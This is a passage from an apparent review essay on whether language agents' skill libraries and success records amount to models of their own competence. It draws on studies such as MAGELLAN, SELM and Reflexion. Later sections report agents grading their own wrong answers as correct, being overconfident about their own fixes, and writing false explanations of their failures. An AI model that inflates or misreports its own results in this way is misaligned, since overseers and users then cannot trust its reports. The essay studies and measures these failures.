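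The estimate is more cautious than the raw success rate when there is little evidence. After one success in one attempt, the raw rate is 1, while the Beta mean is 0.67. Seven successes in 10 attempts give the same Beta mean, but with a standard deviation of 0.13 instead of 0.24. A library should therefore keep the counts and not just the mean.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, built a skill library that keeps these counts. They also worked out when the Beta mean beats the raw rate. If the true success rate is θ, the Beta mean has an equal or smaller expected squared error when

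θ(1 − θ) ≥ n / (8n + 4).

For ten attempts, this holds for true rates between about 0.14 and 0.86, so if the second agent's true rate is 0.1, the raw rate would be the better estimate.

The harness uses the estimates to manage the library. By default, it retires a skill that has failed at least three times and has an estimated success rate below 0.45. It revises a skill if the same kind of failure occurs twice. In the example, it would retire the second agent's program and keep the first agent's, possibly with a repair. The base model receives the warnings and repairs, but not the numbers.

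Wu and colleagues compared this method with raw success rates on 40 financial tasks. With their own harness, each of two models solved 28 tasks using the Beta-style estimates, compared with 15 and 18 using raw rates. With another harness, the models solved 21 and 26 tasks using the estimates, compared with 21 and 23 using raw rates. Many of the raw-rate runs in the first harness ended before producing a valid output, so better estimates explain only part of the large gap there.

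Counts alone don't solve the problem of untried tasks. A skill with no record starts at 0.5 however difficult it is.

### MAGELLAN, a competence model that guides practice

The clearest positive example, MAGELLAN, doesn't have a skill library. It is part of an agent that learns by changing its base model's weights, and it chooses which goals the agent practises. Gaven and colleagues wanted the agent to avoid wasting time on goals that were impossible or already mastered.

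They tested it in Little-Zoo, a text game they built for the test. Each goal combines an instruction, such as "Grow lion", with a set of objects in the scene. To grow a lion, the agent has to water a seed, feed the grown plant to a baby herbivore, and feed the grown herbivore to the baby lion. This takes at least ten actions, and the agent is allowed 15. If the scene has no water, the goal is impossible. In the experiments, 80% of the goals were impossible, 16% required only picking something up, and 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

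MAGELLAN works as follows:

1. The language model processes a description of the goal and the scene. This produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that the model computes internally.
2. A small neural network with one layer of 128 units turns the hidden state into C(g), the predicted probability of success at goal g.
3. The agent attempts a goal. Training then adjusts the predictor to match the outcomes of the last 5,000 attempts, with recent ones used more often.
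4. MAGELLAN keeps older versions of the predictor and calculates learning progress as |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|.
5. The agent picks goals in proportion to their learning progress, with some chosen at random.

If the prediction for growing carrots has risen from 0.2 to 0.6, the learning progress is 0.4. For a mastered goal whose prediction has risen from 0.98 to 0.99, it is 0.01, so the agent will practise growing carrots 40 times as often, apart from its random choices. Because learning progress is an absolute value, the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting.

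Gaven and colleagues ran each condition eight times using Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million weights. With 25,000 goals and 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach a success rate of at least 90% in every category. A method that used experts' goal categories learned faster, partly because those categories put all the impossible goals in a single group, which made them easy to avoid.

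They also measured how far the predictions were from actual success rates on goals that the agent had never practised.

| Goal | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Expert categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Average error | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

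Keeping a separate record for each goal fails on new goals, because they have no record and the method predicts 0 by default. Its perfect score on carnivores is accidental: agents trained with that method never learned to grow them, so 0 happened to be correct. MAGELLAN overestimated how well the agent's skill with carnivores would extend to new cases.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training. MAGELLAN outperformed the other methods that had no expert help when the agent was in the middle of learning something, because its estimates carried over to the new goals. It had no advantage when the agent wasn't making progress on anything.

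The predictor worked best with its own trainable copy of the language model's representations. With a frozen language model, the agent got no further than growing plants. This suggests that a frozen model's representations of task similarity may not be enough to predict competence, though a much larger model might start with better ones.

MAGELLAN passes all five tests within its small world, but it passes the last only in a limited sense, because MAGELLAN affects what the agent practises and not which requests the agent declines. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising their results to real-world settings.

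### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a larger language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its chance of success. At every step in ALFWorld, the household game, the agent wrote an action and a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the attempt would succeed. Training changed the weights, using a reward that included 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the confidence as a fraction and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This term is one minus the Brier score for a single prediction. The agent made six attempts at each training task, so it learned from failures as well as successes.

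Before this training, the agent's first confidence estimate contained no information. When Hathidara had the agent always choose the most probable output, it gave exactly 0.50 at the first step of all 64 tasks checked. Its average confidence over the first three steps, however, ranked the tasks well, with an AUROC of 0.825, so much of its ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones appeared only after it had seen how the environment responded.

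The table shows the results on live ALFWorld tasks that the agent hadn't trained on. The ranges cover four versions of the reward.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at the first step | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| AUROC over the first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.25 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Tasks solved | 20% | 19–20% |

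The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success rate after sorting the predictions into ten ranges. The drop is less impressive than it looks because, as Hathidara points out, much of what the agent learned was that it usually fails. Failed attempts last longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. A constant prediction of 0.057 would have almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054, about as good as the weakest trained version.

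The rise in AUROC is better evidence of self-knowledge, because a constant prediction would score 0.5. It came from the agent recognising earlier which tasks it would fail. When the agent made several attempts at the same ALFWorld task, training didn't detectably improve its ability to tell which of them would succeed. This ability improved somewhat in TextWorld, another text game, but a control experiment couldn't establish whether the confidence reward was the cause.

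The better estimates did not help in choosing which tasks to attempt, either. If the agent had attempted only the half of the ALFWorld tasks with the highest early confidence, it would have succeeded on 36% of them before training and 35% to 36% afterwards.

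## The argument that a skill library is a competence model

MAGELLAN and Hathidara's agent both needed extra training to estimate their chances of success. Many agents already have a skill library, and if the library could serve as a competence model, that training might be unnecessary. The case for this has four premises:

1. Each entry is in the library because the agent succeeded with it.
2. So the entries together carry information about what the agent can do.
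3. The agent consults the library when it decides what to do.
4. Anything that carries such information, and guides the agent's choices by it, is a model of the agent's competence.

This argument is a reconstruction. Papers on language agents contain versions of its premises, but no author seems to combine them this way.

### Entries that the agent didn't earn

Many libraries contain skills that the agent has never used successfully. The agent in *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes and tests its own skills, but it can also load skills written by people through the same skill bank. A skill that doesn't work can also pass an admission check.

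An imperfect check still provides evidence that a stored program works, but the evidence is weaker. Suppose 60 of 100 new programs work, and the check passes 90% of the working programs and 20% of the faulty ones. It then admits 54 working programs and 8 faulty ones, so 87% of the programs in the library work, compared with 60% before the check.

Imported skills can do more damage. If a developer adds 62 downloaded programs and the agent can use only 30% of them, the share of the library that works falls to 59%. A program in the library is then no more likely to work than a new, unchecked one.

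The remedy is to record where each entry came from. Li points out that ordinary version control records who changed a file and when, but not which attempt or test justified admitting a skill. If the library records that too, the first premise holds for the skills the agent earned.

### What an entry is evidence of

An entry records one success with one base model in one environment. The library may leave out everything the base model can do unaided. In some libraries, an entry even suggests that the base model is weak at that skill.

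*SkillMentor* (Bao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a small "mentor" model to find and correct the weaknesses of another agent, whose weights stayed frozen. The mentor writes test tasks, and the agent and a strong reference model both attempt them. When the reference model does much better, the mentor writes a skill to close the gap. The skill enters the library only if it raises the agent's score on that task by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each entry therefore marks something the agent did badly without it.

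In AppWorld, a simulated world of apps, an agent using the model Qwen3.5-4B ended up with 42 skills, while one using the larger Qwen3.5-9B ended up with 29 but solved more tasks (41.0% compared with 35.1%). Ranking the two agents by library size would therefore put them in the wrong order. Bao and colleagues describe the library as an "interpretable map of executor deficiencies", where the executor is the agent that does the tasks.

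MUSE-Autoskill's library has the opposite meaning, because the agent writes skills from its own attempts at tasks. On 75 tasks from SkillsBench, the agent produced a usable skill for 47. Without any skills, it had scored 74.9% on those 47 tasks and 46.95% on all 75. Both figures amount to about 35.2 tasks' worth of reward, so the agent must have scored almost nothing on the 28 tasks for which it had no skill. On this benchmark, a missing skill was therefore a very good sign that the agent couldn't do the task. This is partly circular, since the skills came from attempts at the same tasks, and it doesn't show that the library would predict success on new ones.

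So the second premise holds only for a reader who knows how entries get into the library. A student's certificates and her list of corrected mistakes both carry information about her abilities, but they shouldn't be read the same way.

### Choosing by resemblance

Most libraries don't influence an agent's choices in the way the third premise requires. An embedding search finds the entries most similar to the task, but it doesn't test whether the agent can do the task.

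Voyager chooses tasks using a record of its competence: its lists of completed and failed tasks, which Wang and colleagues describe as reflecting the agent's "capabilities frontier". It does not use its skill library to make this choice.

The argument also has a gap. A stored program guides the agent because its text describes how to do something, but the information about competence is that the program once passed a check. An agent that retrieves programs by resemblance would behave the same way if its library held identical programs that had never been tested, so the information about competence plays no part in its choices.

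The best reply is that designers could make the third premise true, even though it is false of Voyager and similar agents. *Skill-V* (2026) describes a library that separates whether a skill is relevant to a task from whether it applies to that task, and uses the outcomes of attempts to test and correct what is stored. Agents that use Anthropic's skill packages have the name and description of every installed skill in their context when a request arrives, so this list could affect whether they accept the request.

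### The toolbox objection

A skill library may reflect what an agent can do without being a model of the agent. A carpenter's toolbox is similar. If it holds dovetail chisels but no pipe wrench, she probably makes furniture and doesn't fix sinks. She may even look through it before she accepts a job. But the toolbox isn't a model of her, because it doesn't represent anything about her.

A carpenter can make her own tools, so Li's claim that an agent develops its own skills but not its tools doesn't answer the objection. A wooden guide that she built and adjusted over many years has much the same history as a skill, and it still doesn't represent her.

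A better answer depends on the difference between carrying information about something and representing it. On a common view in philosophy, something represents a fact only if it could get that fact wrong, as a birth certificate can with a person's age. By this standard, a tree's rings carry information about its age but don't represent it, because they can't be wrong. A stored program can have a bug, just as a chisel can be blunt, but neither flaw is a false statement about the owner. A recorded success rate of 0.8 is incorrect if the agent succeeds only 30% of the time.

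An entry with no success rate could still count as a claim about the agent if the harness used it as one. Suppose a harness accepts a task only if the library has a tested skill for it. An entry then works as a claim that the agent can do the task, and this claim will sometimes be false. The same would be true of a carpenter's tools if she kept only those she had mastered and took only the jobs they covered. So the toolbox objection holds for libraries that agents use only as a source of procedures, but not for those whose entries or attached records determine what the agent attempts.

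### Success records in SELM

*SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that attaches two numbers to each skill. One, called confidence, works much like ExpeL's importance count. After a batch of tasks, language models analyse some of the trajectories and can upvote or downvote a skill, which raises or lowers its confidence by one.

The other number, utility, comes from the results themselves. Every task earns a reward between 0 and 1. By default, half of it depends on solving the task completely and half on partial progress. After each batch, SELM takes the average reward r̄ of the tasks for which it retrieved the skill, and updates the skill's utility u:

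u ← 0.6u + 0.4r̄.

If a skill has a utility of 0.44 and the three tasks that used it earn 1, 0.5 and 0, then r̄ is 0.5 and the new utility is 0.6 × 0.44 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.46.

SELM uses these numbers in three ways:

- To retrieve skills, it ranks those in the right category by 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × utility, and puts the top three into the context. A skill with a relevance of 0.9 and a utility of 0.2 scores 0.48. It loses to a less relevant skill with a relevance of 0.6 and a utility of 0.7, which scores 0.66.
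- To clean up the library, it retires a skill if its utility falls below 0.05 or its confidence falls to zero. Retired skills go into a "graveyard", and no later skill can have the same name.
- To decide which attempts to study, it compares each task's reward with the average utility of the skills it retrieved for that task. The attempts with the largest gaps get the most attention.

The records help the agent. On SpreadsheetBench, a set of real spreadsheet-editing requests, SELM with Claude Opus 4.6 solved 56.5% of tasks. It solved 49.2% when utility had no effect on retrieval, and 46.3% without any utility score.

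However, utility is a poor measure of what a skill contributes, because all three skills retrieved for a task get the same credit. Hu and colleagues print four skills from a library for another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Three of them, on saving files, handling dates and matching data between sheets, have utilities of 0.43, 0.44 and 0.44. The fourth has a utility of 0.70, although its text is mostly a log of edits to other skills, which seems unlikely to help with spreadsheet tasks.

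The same flaw brings utility closer to a competence estimate, because utility measures how well the agent does, using all its other skills and abilities too, on the kind of task for which SELM retrieves the skill. The average utility of the retrieved skills is therefore a rough prediction of the reward for a new task. SELM calculates this prediction only after the attempt and compares it with the result. A harness could just as easily calculate it beforehand and decline tasks with a low prediction.

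Predicting success from utility might not work well in practice. If most skills have utilities as similar as 0.43 and 0.44, the predictions will be almost the same for every task and won't help the agent choose among tasks. Hu and colleagues tested whether utility improves performance, which doesn't show how well it predicts success. They also call the average utility "the library's current belief about those skills", so they treat it as information about the skills, not the agent.

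### Written notes in MUSE-Autoskill

MUSE-Autoskill, by Lin and colleagues, records experience with each skill as text instead of numbers. Each skill has its own file, .memory.md, to which the agent adds notes after using the skill. The notes can cover known failure modes, input format quirks and performance problems. When the agent loads the skill again, it also gets the notes.

A note can be more useful than a success rate. Suppose a skill for reading invoices works half the time. A utility of 0.5 doesn't help the agent predict which invoices will cause trouble, but a note that the skill fails on scanned pages does. However, the notes may leave out how often the skill worked, and they may be wrong, since the agent writes them itself.

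The agent also sees the notes only when it loads a skill, after choosing it from a catalogue of names, descriptions, inputs and outputs. The notes can easily change how the agent uses the skill, but they have less influence on whether it selects the skill or accepts the task.

Records like these are still unusual. Lin and colleagues compared ten skill systems and found only two, including their own, that fully keep experience for each skill across tasks.

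### Four thought experiments

A competence model should change when the agent's competence changes and otherwise stay much the same. Four imagined cases test whether a skill library does this.

First, suppose a developer copies a strong agent's library to an agent with a weaker base model. The estimates in a competence model should fall, by more for some tasks than for others, but the copied library doesn't change.

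In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this experiment with published skills that already worked well for a strong model. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved without and with the skills. OfficeQA has questions about old US Treasury documents, and DABench has questions about data files.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 (strong) | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
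|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 59.0 and 67.5 | 48.0 and 39.5 | 15.5 and 25.5 |
| OfficeQA | 52.9 and 57.1 | 21.4 and 14.3 | 17.1 and 8.6 |
| DABench | 82.0 and 86.0 | 77.3 and 81.3 | 74.7 and 68.7 |

Two small Qwen models also did worse with the skills, so the weaker models did worse in six of eight tests overall. Lan and colleagues attribute this to steps that the skills leave out and a strong model adds by itself. In one task, a weak model checked only that a spreadsheet recalculated without errors, and didn't reopen it to inspect the cells it had changed. After the researchers' system added missing steps like this to the skills, the weaker models did better with the skills than without them in all eight tests.

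Other copied skills have helped weaker models. In *SkillCommit* (2026), skills from two larger models raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B by an average of 26 and 21 percentage points. Bao and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they gave the 9B model's library to the 4B model. The 4B model's success rate rose from 24.4% to 31.3%, but it reached 35.1% with its own library. So copied skills can help or harm, and a reader can't tell which from the entries alone.

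If a developer replaces the base model but keeps the same skill library, a competence model should treat its old estimates as rough guesses and revise them quickly. Replacing the model does not change a library without success records, even if half of its skills no longer work.

Success records help here only if old results lose influence. Suppose a skill worked in 80 of 100 attempts with the old model but works only 30% of the time with the new one. After 20 more attempts with 6 successes, the Beta mean for the pooled results is 87/122 = 0.71, which is far too high. A utility score like SELM's would be about 0.34 after five updates, because the old value then has a weight of 0.6⁵, or 8%.

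But SELM updates a skill's utility only when it retrieves the skill, and a low utility makes retrieval less likely. A skill that the old model couldn't use may therefore keep its low utility, or stay in the graveyard, even if the new model could use it well.

A better model may also make some skills unnecessary. *Beyond Gain* (2026) argues that a library should retire a skill once the model can do without it, and that the skill's gain (the success rate with it minus the rate without it) can't identify these cases. The gain is zero whether the model succeeds 95% of the time with and without the skill or only 5% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires measuring each model's success rate without the skill, and few libraries contain that figure.

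Now suppose someone deletes the library, but the model can rewrite every skill in it. A competence model should hardly change, though its estimates might drop for tasks with a tight step limit, since rewriting a skill takes steps. But if the library is read as a list of the agent's abilities, an empty one implies that the agent can't do anything.

Something like this has happened on a smaller scale. Voyager did almost as well without its library in a new world, and *Beyond Gain* reports that removing the skills its method identified as unnecessary did not detectably reduce performance on SkillsBench. If the deletion also destroyed the success records, the agent could still do what it did before but would no longer have the evidence that it could.

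In the last case, two agents with different base models share one library. A competence model should have separate estimates for each agent, but the library has only one set of entries. Adding success records doesn't solve the problem if the agents share those too. If one agent succeeds with a skill in 18 of 20 attempts and the other in 2 of 20, the pooled estimate is 0.5, while separate Beta means would be 0.86 and 0.14.

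*SkillOrchestra* (2026) describes a system that keeps the estimates separate. A coordinating model assigns each step of a task to one of several agents. The agents share one list of skills, but the system keeps a separate Beta distribution for each combination of agent and skill. The coordinator identifies the skills the next step needs and picks the agent with the highest estimated competence after subtracting a penalty for cost. On 100 tasks from the question-answering benchmark FRAMES, accuracy was 85.0% with the skills and records and 71.0% without them.

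The skills in SkillOrchestra are descriptions of abilities, such as symbolic logic, not procedures. The coordinator also holds all the estimates, so it has a competence model of the agents, but the agents don't have one of themselves.

Sharing can still improve the procedures. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test accuracy of 73.1% with skills developed from several models' attempts, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% when the skills came from a single model. Designers therefore have a reason to mix agents' experience, but mixing makes the library a worse record of what any one agent can do.

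### Weak, middle and strong versions of the claim

The weak version of the claim is that a skill library is evidence about an agent's competence. Bao and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that their library provides an "interpretable view of executor capabilities". *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) mentions that Voyager measures its progress partly by the number of distinct skills.

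This version is true but modest. A person's bookshelf is evidence of what she knows, but it isn't a model of her knowledge. The claim also needs a condition, because a large library can be a sign of strength in one system and of weakness in another.

The middle version is that a library together with records of outcomes is a partial competence model. Nobody seems to state this directly, though several papers contain parts of it. Li's definition of a library already includes usage statistics and similar data, so a library with outcome records is still a library. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) lists a "capability registry" as the explicit form an agent's self-model could take, but such a registry doesn't have to contain any procedures.

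The middle version is the most interesting one that could be true of a real agent. For it to hold, the records would have to include failures and belong to one particular combination of base model and harness, and the harness would have to use them to decide whether to accept a task. SELM's records include failures, but SELM uses them to choose among skills, not to turn down tasks. Even an ideal version would be a partial competence model, because it would have little information about tasks the agent can do without a skill.

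No author discussed here holds the strong version of the argument, that the library is the agent's self-knowledge. Liu and van der Schaar come closest, because they credit Voyager with knowledge of its own abilities. But they attribute this knowledge to Voyager "tracking its capabilities", and they classify the skill library as long-term memory. Yang's design also separates skills from the self-model.

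A library of working programs also covers too little to be self-knowledge. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes self-knowledge as covering a system's abilities, limitations, learning processes and behavioural tendencies, and such a library contains almost nothing about the last three. Even if the library is part of the agent, as Otto's notebook may be part of his memory, that doesn't make its contents self-knowledge. Otto may know the museum's address through his notebook, but that is knowledge about the museum.

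## How accurately agents record their own successes and failures

A skill library can be a partial model of an agent's competence only if it records successes and failures correctly. That depends on how each attempt is judged. A game such as ALFWorld can report whether an attempt succeeded, and a program can run tests on code. Most everyday requests have neither check, so a language model has to judge the result, and it is often the same model that made the attempt.

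Games and tests also give some wrong results, as WebArena's checker does, but a model that misunderstood a request while working will probably misunderstand it in the same way when it checks its own work.

### What a lenient judge does to a success rate

Suppose an agent's true success rate is θ, and its judge accepts a share s of the correct attempts and a share ℓ of the wrong ones. The recorded success rate is then

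sθ + ℓ(1 − θ).

In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that wrote database queries and graded them itself. It accepted 90% of its correct queries and 76% of its wrong ones. At those rates, an agent that succeeds on 54% of tasks would record a success rate of 84%, and one that succeeds on 30% would record 80%. The records would overstate both agents' success and shrink the 24-point difference between them to about 3 points.

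More attempts don't help, because the recorded rate converges on the wrong number. A developer could solve the formula for the true rate, but measuring s and ℓ requires the correct answers for a sample of tasks.

The same researchers had three models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 accepted 41%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini accepted 54%. The conditions differed slightly, so these figures can't be used to rank the models, but accepting wrong answers isn't limited to small models.

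### Agents reviewing their own work

An agent might grade its work more accurately if it carefully inspected the finished result first. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 difficult software problems. For each of three models, one copy wrote a fix and other copies estimated the chance that it would work. Some estimated this before any work began, with access only to the problem and the existing code, while others did so after reviewing the finished fix.

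The reviewers were too optimistic. With GPT-5.2-Codex, they gave the fixes an average 73% chance of working, but only 35% worked. Inspecting the fixes didn't help them tell good ones from bad ones.

| Model | AUROC before the work | AUROC after reviewing the fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 |

With only 100 problems, none of these differences is statistically significant on its own. But the reviewers had strictly more information, so it is surprising that they did no better. Seeing a plausible fix may have raised their confidence even when the fix was wrong. On one problem, the early estimate was 45% because the model had identified a technical detail it would not be able to look up. The reviewer read reasonable-looking code and estimated 82%, but the fix failed.

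Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate, which made them less overconfident. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by almost the same amount for working and failing fixes, so the search for bugs lowered its confidence without helping it tell the two apart. With the other two models, the estimates fell further for failing fixes, but that difference could be due to chance.

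Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success again after every step of a software task. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the problem.

### How inflated grades spread

A wrong grade does more damage once an agent stores it and uses it to choose or weigh past attempts. Asadolahi and colleagues call this the Echo Gap. In their notation, memory i has a stored grade rᵢ and a true value Uᵢ, which is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Its bias is bᵢ = rᵢ − Uᵢ, and nᵢ is the number of times the agent reuses it. An Echo Gap exists when, among the wrong memories,

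E[bᵢ | Uᵢ = 0] > 0 and Cov(bᵢ, nᵢ | Uᵢ = 0) > 0.

In words, wrong attempts get grades that are too high, and the agent reuses the most overrated ones most often.

They also prove a theorem about how much inflated grades matter. In it, a memory's influence is the chance that the agent retrieves it multiplied by the weight the agent then gives it. Inflated grades can raise either factor.

The retrieval channel operates when the search favours high grades. The theorem assumes that the chance of retrieving a memory with grade Q is proportional to e^(Q/T), so a lower T means a stronger preference for high grades. Suppose two of ten memories are wrong and T = 1. If the wrong memories are graded 0 and the correct ones 1, each wrong memory has a weight of e⁰ = 1 and each correct one e¹ = 2.72, so the wrong ones account for 2/(2 + 21.7) = 8% of retrievals. If the wrong memories are also graded 1,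 they account for 20%, or 2.4 times as much. With T = 0.5, the same misgrading raises their share from 3% to 20%, a factor of 6.

The trust channel operates even when the search considers only similarity. If the agent gives three times as much weight to a memory marked correct as to one marked wrong, marking a wrong memory correct triples its influence. When the search also uses grades, the two factors multiply, so in the example with T = 1, wrong memories would have about seven times the influence they have with accurate grades.

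The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, so the open question is whether real agents behave this way. Asadolahi and colleagues tested one on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, the agent received its four most similar past attempts and its own grades for them. A third version used simple software checks to correct the grades. It marked an attempt wrong if the query crashed, gave inconsistent results, returned nothing when the question called for an answer, or filtered on a name that wasn't in the question.

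| Agent | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with corrections | 56.9% |

The agent did better with self-graded memory than with no memory, even though 42% of the attempts it had marked correct were wrong. Correcting the memory improved performance by more than adding the memory had. The checks never used the correct answers and missed many bad memories, but 90% of the memories they flagged were wrong. The performance gains are averages over two runs, in which the corrections added 1.9 and 3.9 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

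The agent's error rate was 32% when none of the four retrieved attempts was a wrong answer marked correct, and 61% when all four were. This difference may overstate the harm from mislabeled attempts, because retrieved attempts come from similar questions, and if the agent got those wrong, the new question is probably hard too. The pattern also appeared within each of BIRD's difficulty levels, which only partly answers this objection. The correction experiment is better evidence, because both agents faced the same questions in the same order.

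A stronger judge only slightly improved the grades on Haiku's factual memories. The correlation between grades and truth rose from 0.22 to 0.32 when GPT-5.4 regraded the memories, and to 0.81 when a checker with access to outside evidence regraded them. When three models from the GPT-5.4 family all agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Different models share many mistakes, so checking one model's grades with another helps less than it appears to.

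### False explanations of failure

An agent can also correctly record that it failed but be wrong about why. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined published logs of GPT-3.5 attempting 134 ALFWorld tasks with Reflexion, which has the agent explain each failure before trying again. The agent wrote at least one reflection in 50 of the tasks. In 16 of those, its memory was what they call "frozen", meaning that at least half of the reflections after the first were near copies of earlier ones.

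None of the 121 reflections from those 16 tasks named the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the correct instructions were in its context at the start of every attempt.

To find out whether these reflections caused the failures, the researchers reran the 16 tasks, erasing the memory before every attempt. The agent solved two of them on its first attempt. Those two had taken 7 and 8 attempts in the original logs. It didn't solve the other 14 within ten attempts, which the researchers attribute to the model's limited ability.

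The logs don't fit this explanation well. The paper lists all 16 original runs as solved after 2 to 14 trials, with the false reflections still in memory, but counts none of them as solved in its summary. It is also odd that an agent would write about a tomato 14 times and then complete a task with a mug. A mismatch between the task numbers in the logs and those in the game files would produce much the same result, so the figure of 0 out of 121 needs independent confirmation.

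A later model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections on the same 16 tasks but solved only two of them. Mistaking one task for another may therefore be mainly a problem of older models, and describing a task correctly doesn't make an agent able to do it.

More detailed feedback may help agents explain their failures. When software added to the prompt a list of actions the game had rejected, GPT-3.5 named the right object in 86% of its reflections and solved three of the tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems where tests show exactly which case failed, memory stopped changing on 17% of the problems that needed reflections, compared with 82% on WebShop, where the agent learned only whether it had passed. Programming and shopping differ in many other ways, so feedback is only one possible reason for the gap.

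### Lessons written after bad luck

An agent can draw the wrong lesson from a correctly recorded failure if the failure was bad luck. Suppose one export tool has worked in 202 of 240 runs and another in 145 of 240. If the better tool fails on its next run, its success rate drops from 84.2% to 83.8%, and it is still clearly the right choice. An agent that keeps counts would barely change its estimate, but a written lesson about the failure doesn't automatically weigh it against the earlier runs.

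*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured the effect in 256 invented situations like this one. A scripted agent chose either the better or the worse tool, and the researcher assigned a success or a random failure. A model then wrote a lesson about the run using ReasoningBank's instructions. A fresh session of the same model received the full log of both tools, the result of the last run and one stored note, and chose a tool. The study tested eleven models, and Nakayashiki fixed and published the analysis plan before collecting the data.

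The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

| Stored note | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| A lesson written after a success | 0.4% |
| A lesson written after the failure | 11.6% |
| The same, with an instruction to judge the decision and not the outcome | 7.5% |
| A lesson from one instruction for both outcomes, which allows "no change needed" | 3.1% |

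The lesson gave the model no new information about the tools, but not every switch was a mistake. In half of the situations, the log included a statement that failures were independent, and the failure lesson's effect was only about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the effect was about 18 points, but a recent failure could have been a sign that something had broken.

The models also varied widely. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time after reading a lesson from a failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one of its lessons, Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance". Some current models have largely overcome this problem, at least when they can see the log. Nakayashiki didn't test agents that have only the lesson, which is the usual situation for an agent with a large library.

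After a lucky success with the worse tool, the models still chose the better one nearly every time. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank uses a separate instruction for failures, to explain why the attempt failed and how to prevent this in future, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong.

### Linking lessons to their evidence

An agent should be able to check the source of a lesson that may be wrong. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) built WikiTrace for this purpose in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*. Each lesson links to a short account of why the original attempt succeeded or failed, and to the full trajectory. The agent starts with all the lessons in its context. It is instructed to open a lesson's source if the lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed attempt or conflicts with another lesson, or if an action fails.

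Researchers examined 355 cases in which agents with various kinds of memory failed tasks that the same agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model traced 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The most common problem was that the item was wrong. For instance, ExpeL had written a rule that an ALFWorld task was over once the object was next to a lit lamp, although the attempt from which it drew the rule contradicted this.

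The next table gives averages over eight sets of tasks, including ALFWorld and AppWorld. The last column shows how often each agent failed tasks it usually solves without memory.

| Agent | Average score | Failures on tasks it usually solves |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons with links to their sources | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The agent without memory failed 9.7% of these tasks because its results vary from run to run. The linked version cost 17% more per task than lessons alone.

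Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement over lessons alone to the sources. But only the version that linked lessons to sources had a prompt that encouraged checking, and it also did better in runs where the agent never opened a source. The prompt may have made the agent more selective, since the agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons in those runs. The clearest evidence that the sources helped is that the advantage was largest, at 17 points, when the agent got stuck and looked for a specific fact in an old attempt.

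Linking a lesson to its trajectory makes it possible to check the lesson, but the lesson may still be wrong. The success and failure labels in these tests also came from the benchmarks. If an agent had wrongly labelled a failed attempt as a success, it might make the same mistake when rereading the linked trajectory.

### Nine paid tasks

An accurate record is useful as self-knowledge only if the agent can learn from it what it can and can't do. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine programming tasks. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. For each task, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and was told whether it was correct. All earlier tasks, decisions and results stayed in its context, and it was instructed to treat a failure on an accepted task as a sign of overconfidence.

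Half of the tasks were solvable. The researchers drew the solvable tasks from 271 that every model in the original group had solved, and the unsolvable ones from 193 that none had. Each model went through 512 series of nine tasks, one for each of the 2⁹ possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted every task or declined every task would earn nothing on average, while one with perfect self-knowledge would average 50 cents per offer.

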